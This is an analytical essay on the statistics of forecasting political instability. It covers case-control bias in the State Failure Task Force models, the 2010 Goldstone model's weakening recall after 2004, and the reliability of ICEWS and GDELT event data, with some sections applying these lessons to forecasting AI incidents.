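This distortion matters for claims about causes because researchers often describe a risk factor by how many times it multiplies the probability of an event. King and Zeng concluded that the Task Force's causal inferences were biased in unpredictable directions. But they also report that Task Force members said they had sometimes estimated these multiples from odds ratios, which need no correction and are close to the true multiples when events are rare. In the Brazil example, the odds ratio of 3.1 is much closer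 to the correct 2.9 than 1.6 is. Where the Task Force used odds ratios, its estimates of relative risk were better than the critique assumed. However, its reports never mentioned the method, so readers could not tell which estimates to trust, and the probabilities were wrong whether or not it used odds ratios.

Without correction, case-control sampling also greatly inflates forecast totals. If each of 150 countries had a 1.9% chance of an onset, the expected total would be about three onsets a year. The uncorrected model would give each country a 25% chance, for a total of 37 or 38. Anyone who added up the published probabilities could have noticed that the total exceeded the number of crises that actually occurred.

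Precision, the share of flagged country-years that are real onsets, also looks much better in the sample than it is. If a model catches 80% of onsets and wrongly flags 20% of quiet country-years, its precision is 57% in a sample with three controls per onset but only 7% at a base rate of 1.9%. A government using the model at that base rate would face about thirteen false alarms for every correct warning.

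The correction also exposed a value judgement in the Task Force's flags. If missing a crisis is C times as bad as raising a false alarm, a forecaster should flag a country whenever its odds of crisis exceed 1/C. A cut-off probability of 0.25 means odds of one to three, which looks like a judgement that a miss is three times as bad. King and Zeng suspect that the Task Force may have intended this. But the corrected cut-off of 0.01634 means odds of about one to sixty, so the Task Force was in effect treating a missed crisis as sixty times as bad as a false alarm, though nobody seems to have chosen that figure. It may well be reasonable. King and Zeng note that even sixty might be too low for people who live in a country at high risk, and they suggest surveying policymakers about the figure.

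### The critics' own models

King and Zeng harshly criticized the Task Force's statistics but called its data the best and most carefully collected on state failure. Robert Bates, a Task Force member, suggested the project to them. He and Monty Marshall supplied the data, and the Task Force sent collective written comments. It took four attorneys in Harvard's general counsel's office to make the data public, which suggests the error could easily have stayed hidden. Outsiders could recompute the probabilities from the published tables, but they needed the underlying data to try better models.

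The critics then built their own model, replacing the logistic regression with a "committee" of 13 small neural networks, which can fit curved relationships and interactions between predictors. They also added predictors and handled missing data by multiple imputation, which repeats the analysis with several sets of plausible values filled in. Their model outperformed even the corrected Task Force model, however heavily misses were weighted relative to false alarms.

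King and Zeng roughly rank the changes by how much they altered the results. The sampling correction, which a reader could make with a pocket calculator, comes first, followed by neural networks, the committee, the extra predictors and imputation. King and Zeng chose the networks' settings partly from experience and preliminary analyses, and expected that someone could do better.

By 2010, Goldstone and colleagues at the Task Force had moved to a model with only four variables and no complex interactions. They reported its accuracy with equal error rates among onsets and stable country-years, and neither rate depends on how many controls a researcher draws. They also published the counts of onsets and country-years, which give the base rate that the correction requires.

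### Controls for AI incidents

King and Zeng wrote about wars and diseases, so applying their methods to AI incidents is an inference.

A database that contains only incidents has no controls, so ȳ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Such a database also cannot show which systems are riskier. Suppose 60% of its incidents involve chatbots. If chatbots also make up 60% of deployments without incidents, they are no riskier than other systems, but if they make up 20%, their odds of an incident are six times as high. Adding another thousand incidents would not show which is true, because the database is the same in both cases.

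A modest sample of incident-free deployments would be enough to rank deployments by risk and estimate odds ratios. Somebody with 200 incidents could start by drawing 200 incident-free deployments at random and recording the same fields for them. For rare events, King and Zeng recommend starting with equal numbers of cases and controls, then adding controls until the estimates are precise enough for the purpose. Even five controls per incident would mean only 1,000 incident-free deployments.

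Calculating probabilities also requires τ. Researchers can calculate it for war from a list of wars and a list of countries, but AI has no equivalent lists. One remedy is to draw a separate random sample of deployments and record only whether each had an incident. If five out of 1,000 did, the estimate of τ would be 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

A range like that is still useful, and King and Zeng (2002) show how to calculate with it in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*. In their hypothetical study, 60% of people with heart disease smoke, compared with 49% of people without it. With no information about how common heart disease is, a smoker's risk could be anything from 0% to 100%. If between 5% and 15% of the population has the disease, a smoker's risk is between 6% and 18%. Over that same range, smoking multiplies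 the risk by between 1.46 and 1.53, so the multiple is known much more precisely than the risk itself.

The same would happen with AI. Suppose a model fitted to 200 incidents and 600 controls gives a hospital chatbot a 50% probability of an incident. If τ is 0.1%, the corrected probability is 0.3%, and if τ is 1%, it is 2.9%. A regulator might not know whether to worry about this chatbot, but could still tell which chatbots to inspect first. Collecting more incidents and controls would not narrow the range, because a case-control sample contains no information about τ.

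Analysts have to supply τ themselves. The statistics package Zelig, for example, accepts either a single value or a lower and upper bound. If τ is left out, Zelig doesn't make the case-control correction, and an analyst who overlooked this would repeat the Task Force's mistake.

In small collections with few events, ordinary logistic regression tends to err in the opposite direction, giving probabilities that are too low even when the sample is random. In simulations by King and Zeng with 1,000 observations and events in 2.8% of them, the largest gap between the ordinary method and their improved one averaged about two percentage points. That is much smaller than the error for Brazil, but large relative to a base rate of 2.8%.

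The hardest part would be choosing the right controls. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the public because they sought care and had the right tests. One solution is to choose controls from people who took the same test and turned out to be healthy, though the results then apply only to people like those who took the test.

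Incident databases that depend on press reports have the same weakness. Reporters are more likely to notice a failure at a famous company, so comparing reported failures with all deployments would make fame look like a cause of failure. Drawing controls only from products that the same reporters cover would reduce the bias, but the estimates would not apply to obscure software. The alternative is to record how much press coverage each product gets and adjust for it.

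It is also hard to confirm that a deployment had no incident, since one may have gone unreported. *A Regression-Based Method for Estimating Risks and Relative Risks in Case-Base Studies* (Chui and Lee, 2013) deals with a design that avoids this requirement. In a case-base study, the comparison group is a random sample of the whole population, whether or not its members had the event. An AI researcher could therefore sample from all deployments without proving that each was free of incidents. The recorded incidents would still have to be representative of all incidents, which no choice of comparison group can ensure.

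## The 2010 global model and its decline after 2004

Goldstone and colleagues' 2010 model uses four facts about a stable country to forecast whether a crisis will begin there two years later. In a test on the years 1995 to 2004, 18 of the 21 crises began in countries that the model had ranked in the riskiest fifth. Over the next ten years, about a third of crises did.

### Four predictors, measured two years early

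Regime type is the most powerful of the four predictors. Goldstone and colleagues set aside the 21-point Polity scale and used two of its components, which measure how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people can compete in politics. These gave them five categories:

- Full autocracies have no real contest for the top office and repress political participation (North Korea, Saudi Arabia).
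- Partial autocracies either hold competitive elections but tightly control participation, as apartheid South Africa did, or allow participation but no true contest for the top office, as in Jordan.
- Partial democracies with factionalism choose their leaders in competitive elections, but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all (Venezuela in the early 2000s).
- Partial democracies without factionalism also fall short of fully free elections or fully open participation, but lack this polarisation.
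- Full democracies have free and fair elections and open, well-established participation (Costa Rica, Uruguay).

The second predictor is infant mortality relative to the world average that year, which is a rough measure of poverty and weak government. The third is whether at least four bordering states have a major civil or ethnic conflict, and the fourth is whether the state severely discriminates against at least one minority.

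Of the 141 onsets, 117 were usable, because the rest came too early or in countries too new to have reliable data from two years before. For each usable onset, Goldstone and colleagues drew three controls from the same region and year, 351 in all. If an African country's crisis began in 1969, they picked three African countries that had been stable from 1965 to 1971 and compared all four as they were in 1967. They used conditional logistic regression, which compares each onset only with its own controls, so differences between Africa and Europe, or between the 1960s and the 1990s, aren't mistaken for effects of regime type.

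| Predictor | Compared with | Odds of an onset multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | Full autocracy | 36.9 | 13.5 to 101 |
| Partial autocracy | Full autocracy | 6.4 | 2.5 to 16.0 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Full autocracy | 6.2 | 2.2 to 17.8 |
| Full democracy | Full autocracy | 2.7 | 0.7 to 10.2 |
| Infant mortality at the 75th percentile | 25th percentile | 6.6 | 2.9 to 14.9 |
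| Conflict in four or more neighbours | Three or fewer | 22.0 | 3.4 to 142 |
| State-led discrimination | None | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.5 |

The model has no interaction terms, so these odds ratios multiply. A factional partial democracy with high infant mortality has about 240 times the odds of an onset as a full autocracy with low infant mortality. If the autocracy's chance of an onset were 1 in 2,000 (an invented figure), the partial democracy's would be about 11%. Much of the model's predictive power therefore comes from the factionalism category. Vreeland suspected that this category recorded violence already under way.

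Goldstone and colleagues then chose the warning cut-off that made the error rates among onsets and controls as equal as possible. The model correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the controls.

### Why longer models did no better

Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need many variables, complex interactions and a separate model for each kind of crisis. Their partial list of predictors that added nothing when tested has 38 entries, including income, inflation, ethnic diversity, the share of young people and oil exports. They judged each variable by how much it improved accuracy, and dropped even statistically significant ones that made no appreciable difference.

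A short list was enough partly because many of the candidate variables overlap. Income and population were significant in other researchers' models, but not when Goldstone and colleagues added them to their own. Other candidates hardly change over time. Mountains may help rebels hide, but a country's terrain is the same in the year before a war as it was thirty years earlier, so it is little help in forecasting when war will start.

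When Goldstone and colleagues tried neural networks, the forecasts were not substantially better than those from simpler regressions. This was surprising because King and Zeng's networks had beaten an earlier Task Force model. The five regime categories may explain the result, since a network's main advantage is that it can detect when risk is higher in the middle of a scale than at either end, and the categories already built that pattern into the regression.

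Other work also suggests that the choice of technique matters less than one might expect. In 2012 Jay Ulfelder, one of the 2010 model's creators, ran a tournament of statistical methods for forecasting political change. Most techniques produced similar forecasts when theory and data were held constant, according to the results quoted in The Monkey Cage (2012), a political science blog. They generally separated high-risk from low-risk cases well, but "none was very precise".

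The comparison with a rival model is less convincing than it looks. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin had published a well-known ten-variable model of civil war. It identified 71.3% of the same 115 onsets, compared with 81.7% for the Task Force's model. Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011) objected in *Racing Horses* that these percentages came without confidence intervals. The intervals are roughly 62% to 79% and 73% to 88%, so they overlap, although the Task Force's model also did better on the more numerous controls. A bigger problem is that Goldstone and colleagues had chosen their variables because they worked well on nearly the same data, while Fearon and Laitin had chosen theirs to explain civil wars.

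### The test on 1995–2004

Goldstone and colleagues also ran a test meant to show how well an analyst who had the model in 1994 could have forecast the next decade. It worked as follows:

1. They estimated the model's coefficients from sample data up to 1994.
2. They ranked every eligible country by its risk of an onset in 1995, using its regime type, infant mortality and other predictors as of 1993.
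3. They checked where the countries with onsets in 1995 stood in that ranking.
4. They added the 1995 data, re-estimated the coefficients and ranked countries for 1996 from their 1994 values.
5. They repeated this for each year through 2004.

The ranking required regional adjustments and the sampling correction that King and Zeng had called for. It excluded countries with a crisis in progress, those less than two years old and those with small populations, which left 1,246 country-years. A place in the top fifth of a year's ranking counted as a warning.

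| | Onset two years later | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Other four fifths | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

Warnings preceded 18 of the 21 onsets, a recall of 86%. Only 18 of the 251 warnings were followed by an onset, a precision of about 7%. The four fifths of country-years without a warning had an onset rate of 0.3%, so an onset was about 24 times as likely after a warning.

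The model was right in 81% of country-years, compared with 98% for the useless forecast that always predicts calm.

The test was less strict than it sounds. Re-estimating the coefficients each year kept most later data out of them, but the predictors came from a search of the data through 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets in the test. An analyst in 1994 couldn't have known to use these four variables, or to set the threshold at four neighbours in conflict. Goldstone and colleagues had tried other thresholds and kept the most accurate one, even though only 11 of their 117 onsets occurred in countries above it.

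Future information also leaked into the forecasts in two smaller ways. An analyst forecasting 1996 from 1994 data in real time would have to publish before knowing which countries broke down in 1995, but the re-estimated coefficients included those onsets. Controls also had to remain stable for four years after the year observed, so even the sample "up to 1994" contained some information about later years.

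The four onsets that Goldstone and colleagues added after building the model are the closest thing to unseen cases. The model put Guinea, Iran and Yemen in the top fifth but missed the ethnic war in Thailand. Three out of four is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true recall from 19% to 99%.

### What a 7% warning can support

The model flagged about 25 countries a year, and on average fewer than two of them had an onset of instability in the forecast year. That is too weak a warning to justify evacuating an embassy, cutting off investment or sending troops. It can justify inexpensive steps that do little harm if the warning is wrong, such as assigning another analyst, updating an evacuation plan or commissioning a detailed study of the country.

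Suppose a prevention programme costs $10 million per country per year and halves the chance of an onset (both figures are invented). Running it in the flagged countries would cost about $280 million per crisis prevented, compared with about $1.2 billion if it ran in every country and $6.6 billion if it ran only in the unflagged ones. Warnings that are followed by a crisis 7% of the time can therefore be very useful for deciding where to spend a prevention budget, even though most of the money goes to countries where no crisis was coming.

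Some of the false alarms were also less wrong than the table suggests. The test counted a warning as correct only if an onset came exactly two years later, so if a country broke down after three years, the earlier forecast counted as a false alarm. Fourteen of the 21 onsets came from the top tenth of the rankings, meaning that about 11% of the country-years in that group were followed by an onset. If a country's risk stayed at 11% a year, its chance of an onset would be about 45% over five years and 69% over ten. This is very close to Goldstone and colleagues' separate estimate that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth had an onset within five years and nearly 70% within ten. A development agency planning a ten-year programme can reasonably take the same warning more seriously than an ambassador deciding whether to send staff home this month.

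Official users could easily have got a much stronger impression of the model's accuracy. *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (Goldstone 2008), which advised policymakers on combining the model with expert judgement, put the incidence of crises at roughly 90% for the top tenth of risk scores and 30% to 60% for the next three tenths. But these rates come from the uncorrected case-control samples. In the test on all countries, the rate for the top tenth was 11%. Goldstone told analysts to start by treating a forecast for that group as most likely accurate, which is bad advice when the rate is 11%.

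The same report says that if two independent methods are each 80% accurate and both predict instability, they will be right 96% of the time. That ignores how rare onsets are. If a method catches 80% of onsets and wrongly flags 20% of quiet countries, its prediction of instability multiplies the odds of an onset by four, and the same prediction from two independent methods multiplies them by sixteen. At the test's base rate of 1.7%, the probability of an onset would then be about 22%.

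Still, 22% is a big improvement on 7%, and Goldstone was right to recommend a second method. Goldstone recommended using the model to produce a worldwide watch list, having experts separately analyze strategically important countries, and investigating more closely wherever the two disagree. This suits a weak warning, because the first response to a flag is to find out more. But if analysts act only when both methods agree, recall falls from 80% to 64%.

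### The re-test for 2005–2014

Goldstone and colleagues posted their data and a replication script online, which made their model much easier for others to check than earlier work had been when King and Zeng were writing. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) re-tested the model over a longer span. For 2005 to 2014, only 35.3% of onsets occurred in countries that the model ranked in the top fifth for risk.

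They also found that the model's performance had varied substantially over time and had peaked in 1995–2004. Goldstone and colleagues had used that same decade for validation, so their test measured the model's performance in its best ten years.

The 35.3% almost certainly means six onsets out of 17. The only other count below 50 that gives this percentage is 12 out of 34, and 34 onsets would be far more than the previous decade's 21. Flagging a fifth of countries at random would catch 20% of onsets on average, and would catch at least six of 17 about one time in nine. The later decade therefore provides little evidence that the model was better than chance. If it flagged about as many country-years as before, its precision was roughly 2.4%.

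An obvious possible explanation for the decline is the wave of Arab uprisings that began in Tunisia at the end of 2010 and spread to Egypt, Libya, Syria and other countries. The model was badly suited to predicting them. It treats full autocracy as the safest kind of regime. Its inputs are annual, so a protest movement that grows within weeks doesn't show up in time. Its neighbourhood variable counts armed conflicts in neighbouring countries, but not protests that topple a president there.

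Goldstone described part of this weakness in 2008, noting that the model underestimates risk in poor autocracies and cannot reflect attempts at reform until a year or more after they begin. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari report in *When the Levee Breaks* that earlier attempts to forecast mainly unarmed uprisings did not produce a highly accurate model, and suggest that researchers had tried too narrow a range of methods.

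But Bowlsby and colleagues found that the decline was not simply due to the Arab uprisings. This is plausible because, if the model caught six onsets and missed 11, removing four of the misses would raise recall only to 46%. Returning to 86% would require removing ten of the 11.

They found similar problems in two other models. One, by Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder, forecasts nonviolent uprisings, and the other, by Håvard Hegre and colleagues, forecasts the onset and continuation of armed conflict. Chenoweth also worked on the re-test, so she helped report the weakness of her own earlier model.

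### Chance, selection or changing causes

The recall estimates for both decades are imprecise because the numbers are small. The 95% confidence interval is 64% to 97% for the first decade (18 of 21) and 14% to 62% for the second (six of 17). If true recall had been the same in both decades, a gap at least this large would arise about 0.2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

The case against chance is somewhat weaker than that figure implies. A critic could have compared any two of the six decades from 1955 to 2014, and allowing for those 15 possible pairs raises the probability to as much as 3%. The test also assumes that onsets are independent, but the Arab uprisings helped trigger one another. If four of the 11 misses belonged to that wave and counted as a single miss, the probability for the original comparison would be about 1%, and after allowing for the 15 pairs it would no longer be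 small. Luck probably widened the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Model selection is a second explanation. Goldstone and colleagues searched a large set of variables, categories and thresholds for the combination that best fitted the years through 2003. Some of the patterns they found would have been coincidences that didn't carry over into new data. This would explain the drop that Bowlsby and colleagues found after 2003. But it does not explain why the model performed better in 1995–2004 than in earlier decades, because the search had used those decades too.

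Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, provide some evidence that the core of the 2010 model was not a coincidence. They chose predictors by how well each helped forecast onsets in one set of years, then tested the resulting model on a separate set and saw no sign of overfitting. Three predictors were selected: Polity code, infant mortality and years since the last crisis. The first two closely resemble predictors in the 2010 model. Neighbouring conflict was not selected, and they had excluded state-led discrimination from the start. The area under their one-year model's precision-recall curve was 0.108, or roughly 11% average precision, which is modest but clearly better than the 2% expected from random ranking.

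The remaining explanation, which Bowlsby and colleagues favour, is that the causes of instability change. This fits the peak as well as the decline. Many new and fragile democracies appeared after the Cold War, so a model built around factional partial democracies may have been unusually well suited to the following decade. There were signs of this change by 2008, when Goldstone wrote that a significant number of partial democracies had recently been more stable than the model predicted. Goldstone attributed this mostly to foreign involvement, such as the European Union's negotiations with Turkey and interventions in Côte d'Ivoire and Liberia.

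The results from the other two models support this view less than they appear to. All three models could have done worse because the world changed, or because researchers chose the predictors after seeing the whole data set, as they commonly do. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the search for predictors using only data that existed in 1994, then scoring the resulting model on both later decades. If it did well in 1995–2004 and badly afterwards, changing causes would be the better explanation. If it did badly in both, the original validation result depended heavily on how the predictors were chosen.

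The Task Force kept revising its event list, which may also have contributed to the decline. Baillie and colleagues add that nobody has updated the state-led discrimination variable since 2009, so the 2010 model can no longer make forecasts in its original form. Anyone testing it on later years has to carry old values forward or leave the variable out. The missing data is unlikely to explain most of the decline, since discrimination was the weakest of the four predictors.

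My own reading would give most weight to selection and changing causes together, with chance exaggerating the contrast.

### Tracking an AI forecast over time

For AI incidents, this suggests that one good test period proves little, even if it lasts ten years. A team that forecasts which AI deployments will cause harm should fix its predictors and warning threshold before the test begins, then publish recall and precision separately for each period. It should give counts as well as percentages, because a figure like 35.3% looks far more exact than it is. Readers who know that the result was six of 17 can more easily judge how much of it could be luck.

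AI forecasts may well go out of date faster than political ones. The 2010 model used categories that described kinds of government that had existed for decades, yet it lost most of its recall within ten years. A model trained on the failures of chatbots that only answer questions may be of little use for predicting the failures of agents that can send emails and spend money.

AI forecasters could have the advantage of more events. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 85% to 60%, a team needs about 50 onsets in each of the two periods it compares. At two onsets a year, a program that forecasts national crises would need 25 years per period. A team whose database recorded 50 serious and reasonably independent AI incidents every quarter could detect the same fall in six months if the reporting rate held steady. Otherwise, the team could not tell whether its forecasts had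 got worse or the database had started to receive different incidents.

The team should also ask who will maintain each predictor. A variable that requires experts to score every deployment by hand may improve the first year's forecasts, but the model will stop working if funding for the scoring runs out. Baillie and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only regularly updated public data. An AI team could maintain a simpler model built only on such data and compare its accuracy with the full model's. That would show how much the other predictors add, and the team would still have a working forecast if they became unavailable.

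## ICEWS and forecasts from machine-coded news

The 2010 model relied on annual data, but news reports arrive daily. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which used software to turn millions of news stories into data for forecasting models. *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict* (Schrodt, 2013) puts its funding at $40 million for 2007–2011 and calls it the largest quantitative conflict project since the 1970s. Philip Schrodt, a political scientist, is not an independent source, because his group developed coding software for the project.

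The project aimed to forecast instability in Asia 6 to 24 months ahead with 70–80% accuracy. Its benchmarks for test forecasts were stricter, at 80% accuracy, 75% precision and 80% recall. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) lists the 29 countries the project covered at first. They lie in the US Pacific Command's area, hold about half the world's population and range from China and India to the Comoros.

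### Five events and a file of outcomes

ICEWS forecast five "events of interest", which Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, define roughly as follows:

- A rebellion is organised, armed opposition that seeks autonomy or independence.
- An insurgency is organised opposition that aims to overthrow the central government.
- Ethnic or religious violence is fighting between groups that does not specifically target the government.
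- A domestic political crisis is significant opposition short of rebellion or insurgency, such as a power struggle with disruptive strikes.
- An international crisis is a conflict, or tension that could lead to one, in which a state sends at least 1,000 ground troops beyond its borders.

Their ground-truth file gives every country a 1 or a 0 for each of these events in each month. *Getting Started with ICEWS in Python* (Masad, 2015) shows Canada's row for January 2001, which has five zeros. Because the file includes months with no events, an analyst can use it to calculate base rates and count false alarms without sampling control cases.

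Keeping outcomes in a separate file should also stop a model from using news coverage to predict news coverage, but the separation was incomplete. Schrodt (2010), in *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data*, mentions that machine-coded news was one of the sources for the outcomes, called events of interest, although people checked the final file. If newspapers begin to cover a country more, its predictors and its recorded outcomes could both rise, and a model would look better than it is.

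Lustick and colleagues' file marks every month in which an event was present, not only the month it began. A five-year insurgency is therefore coded 1 for sixty months, only the first of which is an onset. The file now carries a notice that it is no longer supported.

### How software codes a sentence

ICEWS used a coding scheme called CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which reduces a sentence to who did what to whom. Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events*, give this example: "Secretary of State John Kerry complained about Russia's support of Syria's Bashar al-Assad". A dictionary-based program would code it in roughly these steps:

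1. It splits the sentence into a subject (Kerry), a verb phrase (complained about) and an object (Russia's support).
2. It looks up the people and places in a dictionary of actors, which lists Kerry under the US government and Russia under the Russian government.
3. It looks up the verb phrase in another dictionary, which files complaints under "disapprove".
4. It writes the record: US GOVERNMENT / DISAPPROVE / RUSSIAN GOVERNMENT.

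The record leaves out Syria, which was what the complaint was about.

Each type of action also has an intensity score. In the ICEWS data that Masad examined, criticism scores −2, killing someone −10 and praise +3.4. Analysts can count the records for a country each month or average their scores, and use the results as predictors. Ward and colleagues' rebellion model uses the number of hostile statements between government and opposition three months earlier, along with slower-changing factors such as national income and the number of ethnic groups excluded from power.

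The main attraction of machine coding is its speed. Schrodt reports that the software coded about 26 million sentences in six minutes. Collecting the stories and building the dictionaries took much longer, and the dictionaries grew to around 20,000 entries for actors and 15,000 verb phrases.

### Duplicates, wrong actors and a changing press

Many irrelevant stories reached the coding software. Schrodt's group found that the software coded World Cup reports as battles between countries, and that it could code commemorations of the Second World War as new conflict between the United States, Germany and Japan. An early search for news about the country of Jordan returned stories about the basketball player Michael Jordan.

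The same event can also enter the data many times. Local papers reprint agency reports, agencies update a story as it develops or reissue it to fix a spelling mistake, daily summaries repeat it, and rival reporters write their own versions. Schrodt's group discarded stories whose first 48 characters matched and used another filter for reports from different publishers.

Schrodt points out that duplicates can help a forecaster, since editors tend to repeat what they consider important. Duplicates do much more harm to anyone measuring trends over many years, because the amount of repetition also changes. A bombing that would have produced two records in 1998 might produce ten in 2010, after local papers had moved online.

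Miscoded actors are harder to spot. One of the first records Masad prints has a Canadian lawyer as the source, Canadian police as the target and "arrest, detain, or charge with legal action" as the event. A prosecutor may have charged some officers, or the police may have arrested a lawyer and the software reversed the roles. Users of the public data cannot easily check which happened, because only the government's version includes the source texts (Schrodt 2023, *PLOVER Event Data Ontology*).

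Press coverage is uneven as well. In January 1995 Afghanistan was in the middle of a civil war, but Masad's monthly table has only five events there, and their average intensity is mildly cooperative. In a model trained on these counts, the country would be represented as quiet. Schrodt says ICEWS events come disproportionately from Asia, where the project began.

Changes in the number of news sources can look like changes in the world. ICEWS event counts rise in jumps between 1995 and 2001. A member of the ICEWS team told Masad that the jumps came from publishers joining the commercial news feed, and that a dip after 2008 reflected fewer stories overall, possibly because the recession had cut newspaper budgets. Analysts who did not know this could easily conclude that the world grew more turbulent in the late 1990s and calmer during the financial crisis.

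### ICEWS against GDELT

GDELT (Global Data on Events, Language and Tone), created by Kalev Leetaru, also applies CAMEO to world news, but it tries to catalogue as much coverage as possible. *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison*, a 2013 post on the blog Predictive Heuristics, found that GDELT's event counts grew exponentially with its sources, while ICEWS's counts stayed fairly stable even as the number of stories rose. It concluded that GDELT substantially overstates the number of events and that ICEWS misses some. The comparison was not neutral, because the blog belongs to Michael Ward's research group, which worked on ICEWS.

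Wang and colleagues broadly confirmed this ranking. They checked records of protests and found that only 21% of GDELT's working links led to a real protest. A fairer comparison with ICEWS uses the records left after a keyword filter removed obvious errors. Of these, 49.5% in GDELT and about 80% in ICEWS were real protests. Fewer than 20% of the ICEWS records were duplicates.

They also tested whether the data sets agreed about when protests happened in Latin America:

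| Protest data sets compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| ICEWS and GDELT | 0.317 |
| ICEWS and a hand-coded list | 0.229 |
| GDELT and the hand-coded list | 0.222 |

These correlations are low for data sets that are supposed to count the same thing. Agreement improved when Wang and colleagues compared weekly or monthly counts instead of daily ones, and both systems detected the surge of protest in Venezuela in early 2014. Machine-coded news therefore seems better at detecting large upheavals than at recording ordinary protests. This is a problem for early warning because the ordinary protests come before the upheavals.

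Estimates of ICEWS's coding accuracy vary. Ward and colleagues say that informal checks by human graders showed precision rising from 50% to over 70%, close to the 80% or so that human coders achieve at their best. Predictive Heuristics puts it at about 75%. ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, says in a press release that a later program called ACCENT "more than doubled the accuracy" of the software it replaced. Accuracy of 70% can't double, so these figures must reflect different measures or different versions of the software. One likely difference is whether a record counts as correct when the action is right but one of the actors is wrong. Readers can learn little from a news classifier's accuracy figure unless they know how such records were graded.

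### Forecasts that mostly predicted more of the same

The table shows the models' forecasting scores on data held back from training, which look excellent at first. Ward and colleagues built a separate model for each event of interest and forecast three months ahead, half the minimum warning time the project originally aimed for. Schrodt's models used GDELT's records to predict ICEWS's outcomes six months ahead.

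| Event of interest | AUC, Ward and colleagues | Brier score, Ward and colleagues | Precision, Schrodt | Recall, Schrodt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 0.95 | 0.08 | 87% | 67% |
| Insurgency | 0.95 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Ethnic or religious violence | 0.92 | 0.07 | 75% | 84% |
| Domestic political crisis | 0.96 | 0.06 | – | – |
| International crisis, 2005–2006 | – | – | 65% | 66% |
| International crisis, 2007–2008 | – | – | 92% | 64% |
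| International crisis, Ward's test data | 0.98 | 0.03 | – | – |

All four of Schrodt's tests had accuracy above 90%, but only the model for ethnic and religious violence also met the project's benchmarks for precision and recall. The Brier scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If rebellion were present in 10% of country-months, always forecasting 10% would score 0.09, barely worse than the model's 0.08. If it were present in 20%, always forecasting 20% would score 0.16.

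Sean O'Brien, who directed ICEWS at DARPA, published its early results in 2010. Schrodt reports that one contractor's team had beaten the benchmarks for rebellion, insurgency, and ethnic and religious violence. That list excludes domestic political crises and international crises. Tikuisis, Carment and Samy (2012), in *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data*, give a less favourable summary of O'Brien's findings. They report that accuracy was generally above 90%, but that the models correctly predicted fewer than 56% of the times an event began or ended, even with a year's leeway. They also report that forecasts of domestic political crises were poor.

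These findings are compatible because the ground-truth file counts every month of a continuing conflict. If a country has one rebellion in ten years, lasting 60 months, a forecaster could predict for each month whatever was true six months earlier. The forecaster would miss the first six months of the rebellion, catch the other 54 and raise six false alarms after it ends. Accuracy, precision and recall would all be 90%, well above the ICEWS benchmarks, even though the forecaster never warned that a rebellion was coming.

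The models used much more than the previous state of affairs, so this does not show that they had no skill, but it does mean that high scores across all months cannot establish that they could predict new conflicts. For example, Ward and colleagues' models gave very low probabilities to the 2003 ethnic violence in the Solomon Islands, even though they were fitted to data that included that year.

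A later blog post from the same group, Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?*, describes a worldwide model that used event data and flagged a country when its probability of conflict reached 50%. The model caught 199 of 286 cases with 33 false alarms, for a recall of 70% and a precision of 86%. The post calls these cases "onsets" but also reports that only four civil wars began during the test period. If both statements refer to the same test, nearly all of the 286 cases were months of wars already under way.

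At the 50% cut-off, the model predicted none of the four new civil wars. Its probability for Senegal was about one in four the month before fighting began, and its probability for Syria never rose above one in ten. The probabilities for Libya and Nigeria were also low.

Lowering the cut-off also produces more false alarms, which the post illustrates with a simpler annual model of civil war onsets from 2000 to 2009. At a 50% cut-off, that model caught two of 40 onsets with no false alarms. At 10%, it caught 15 but raised 245 false alarms, a precision of about 6%. Goldstone and colleagues' model, which used four slow-moving variables, had a similar precision of 7% but caught a far larger share of onsets.

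Ward and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their tests. They had adjusted their models to do well on the held-back data as well as the training data, which they call "second-order over-fitting". So they ran a further test of the insurgency model on the first three months of 2011, using data they received only after finishing the model. The model gave its highest probabilities to the Philippines and India, which both had insurgencies, but these were already under way. It also gave fairly high probabilities to Nepal, Bangladesh, Laos and Indonesia, none of which had an insurgency according to the ground-truth file. Ward and colleagues count only Nepal as a real false alarm, because the other three had some insurgent activity. Forecasts of such activity may well be useful to an analyst, but excluding them from the false alarms applies a looser standard than the one the project had set.

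### The Carleton study

Tikuisis and colleagues, at Carleton University and Canada's defence research agency, tried to forecast only new crises. They studied 25 countries over four years each, divided into half-months. Six trained experts scored a random sample of about 22 news events per country per month, judging how directly each event affected the state's stability, how many political groups it touched and whether it was worse than what had come before. They counted a half-month as a crisis if any event in it got the worst possible score. If one crisis half-month directly followed another, they dropped the later one, so a model could not score well by predicting that a crisis would continue.

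For 21 of the countries, the data contained 38 crises in 1,711 half-months. The model predicted two crises and got one right. Its accuracy was 97.8%, its precision 50% and its recall 2.6%. Forecasting "no crisis" every time would have been right equally often, in 1,673 half-months. On the four held-out countries, the model predicted no crises and missed all nine that occurred.

Models for four individual countries were each tested on a later year. They missed all six crises in those years and raised nine false alarms, seven of them in Yemen.

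Recall was low partly because Tikuisis and colleagues deliberately set a high cut-off to limit false alarms. They report that choosing the cut-off in other ways did not change their conclusion that precision and recall were too low for practical use.

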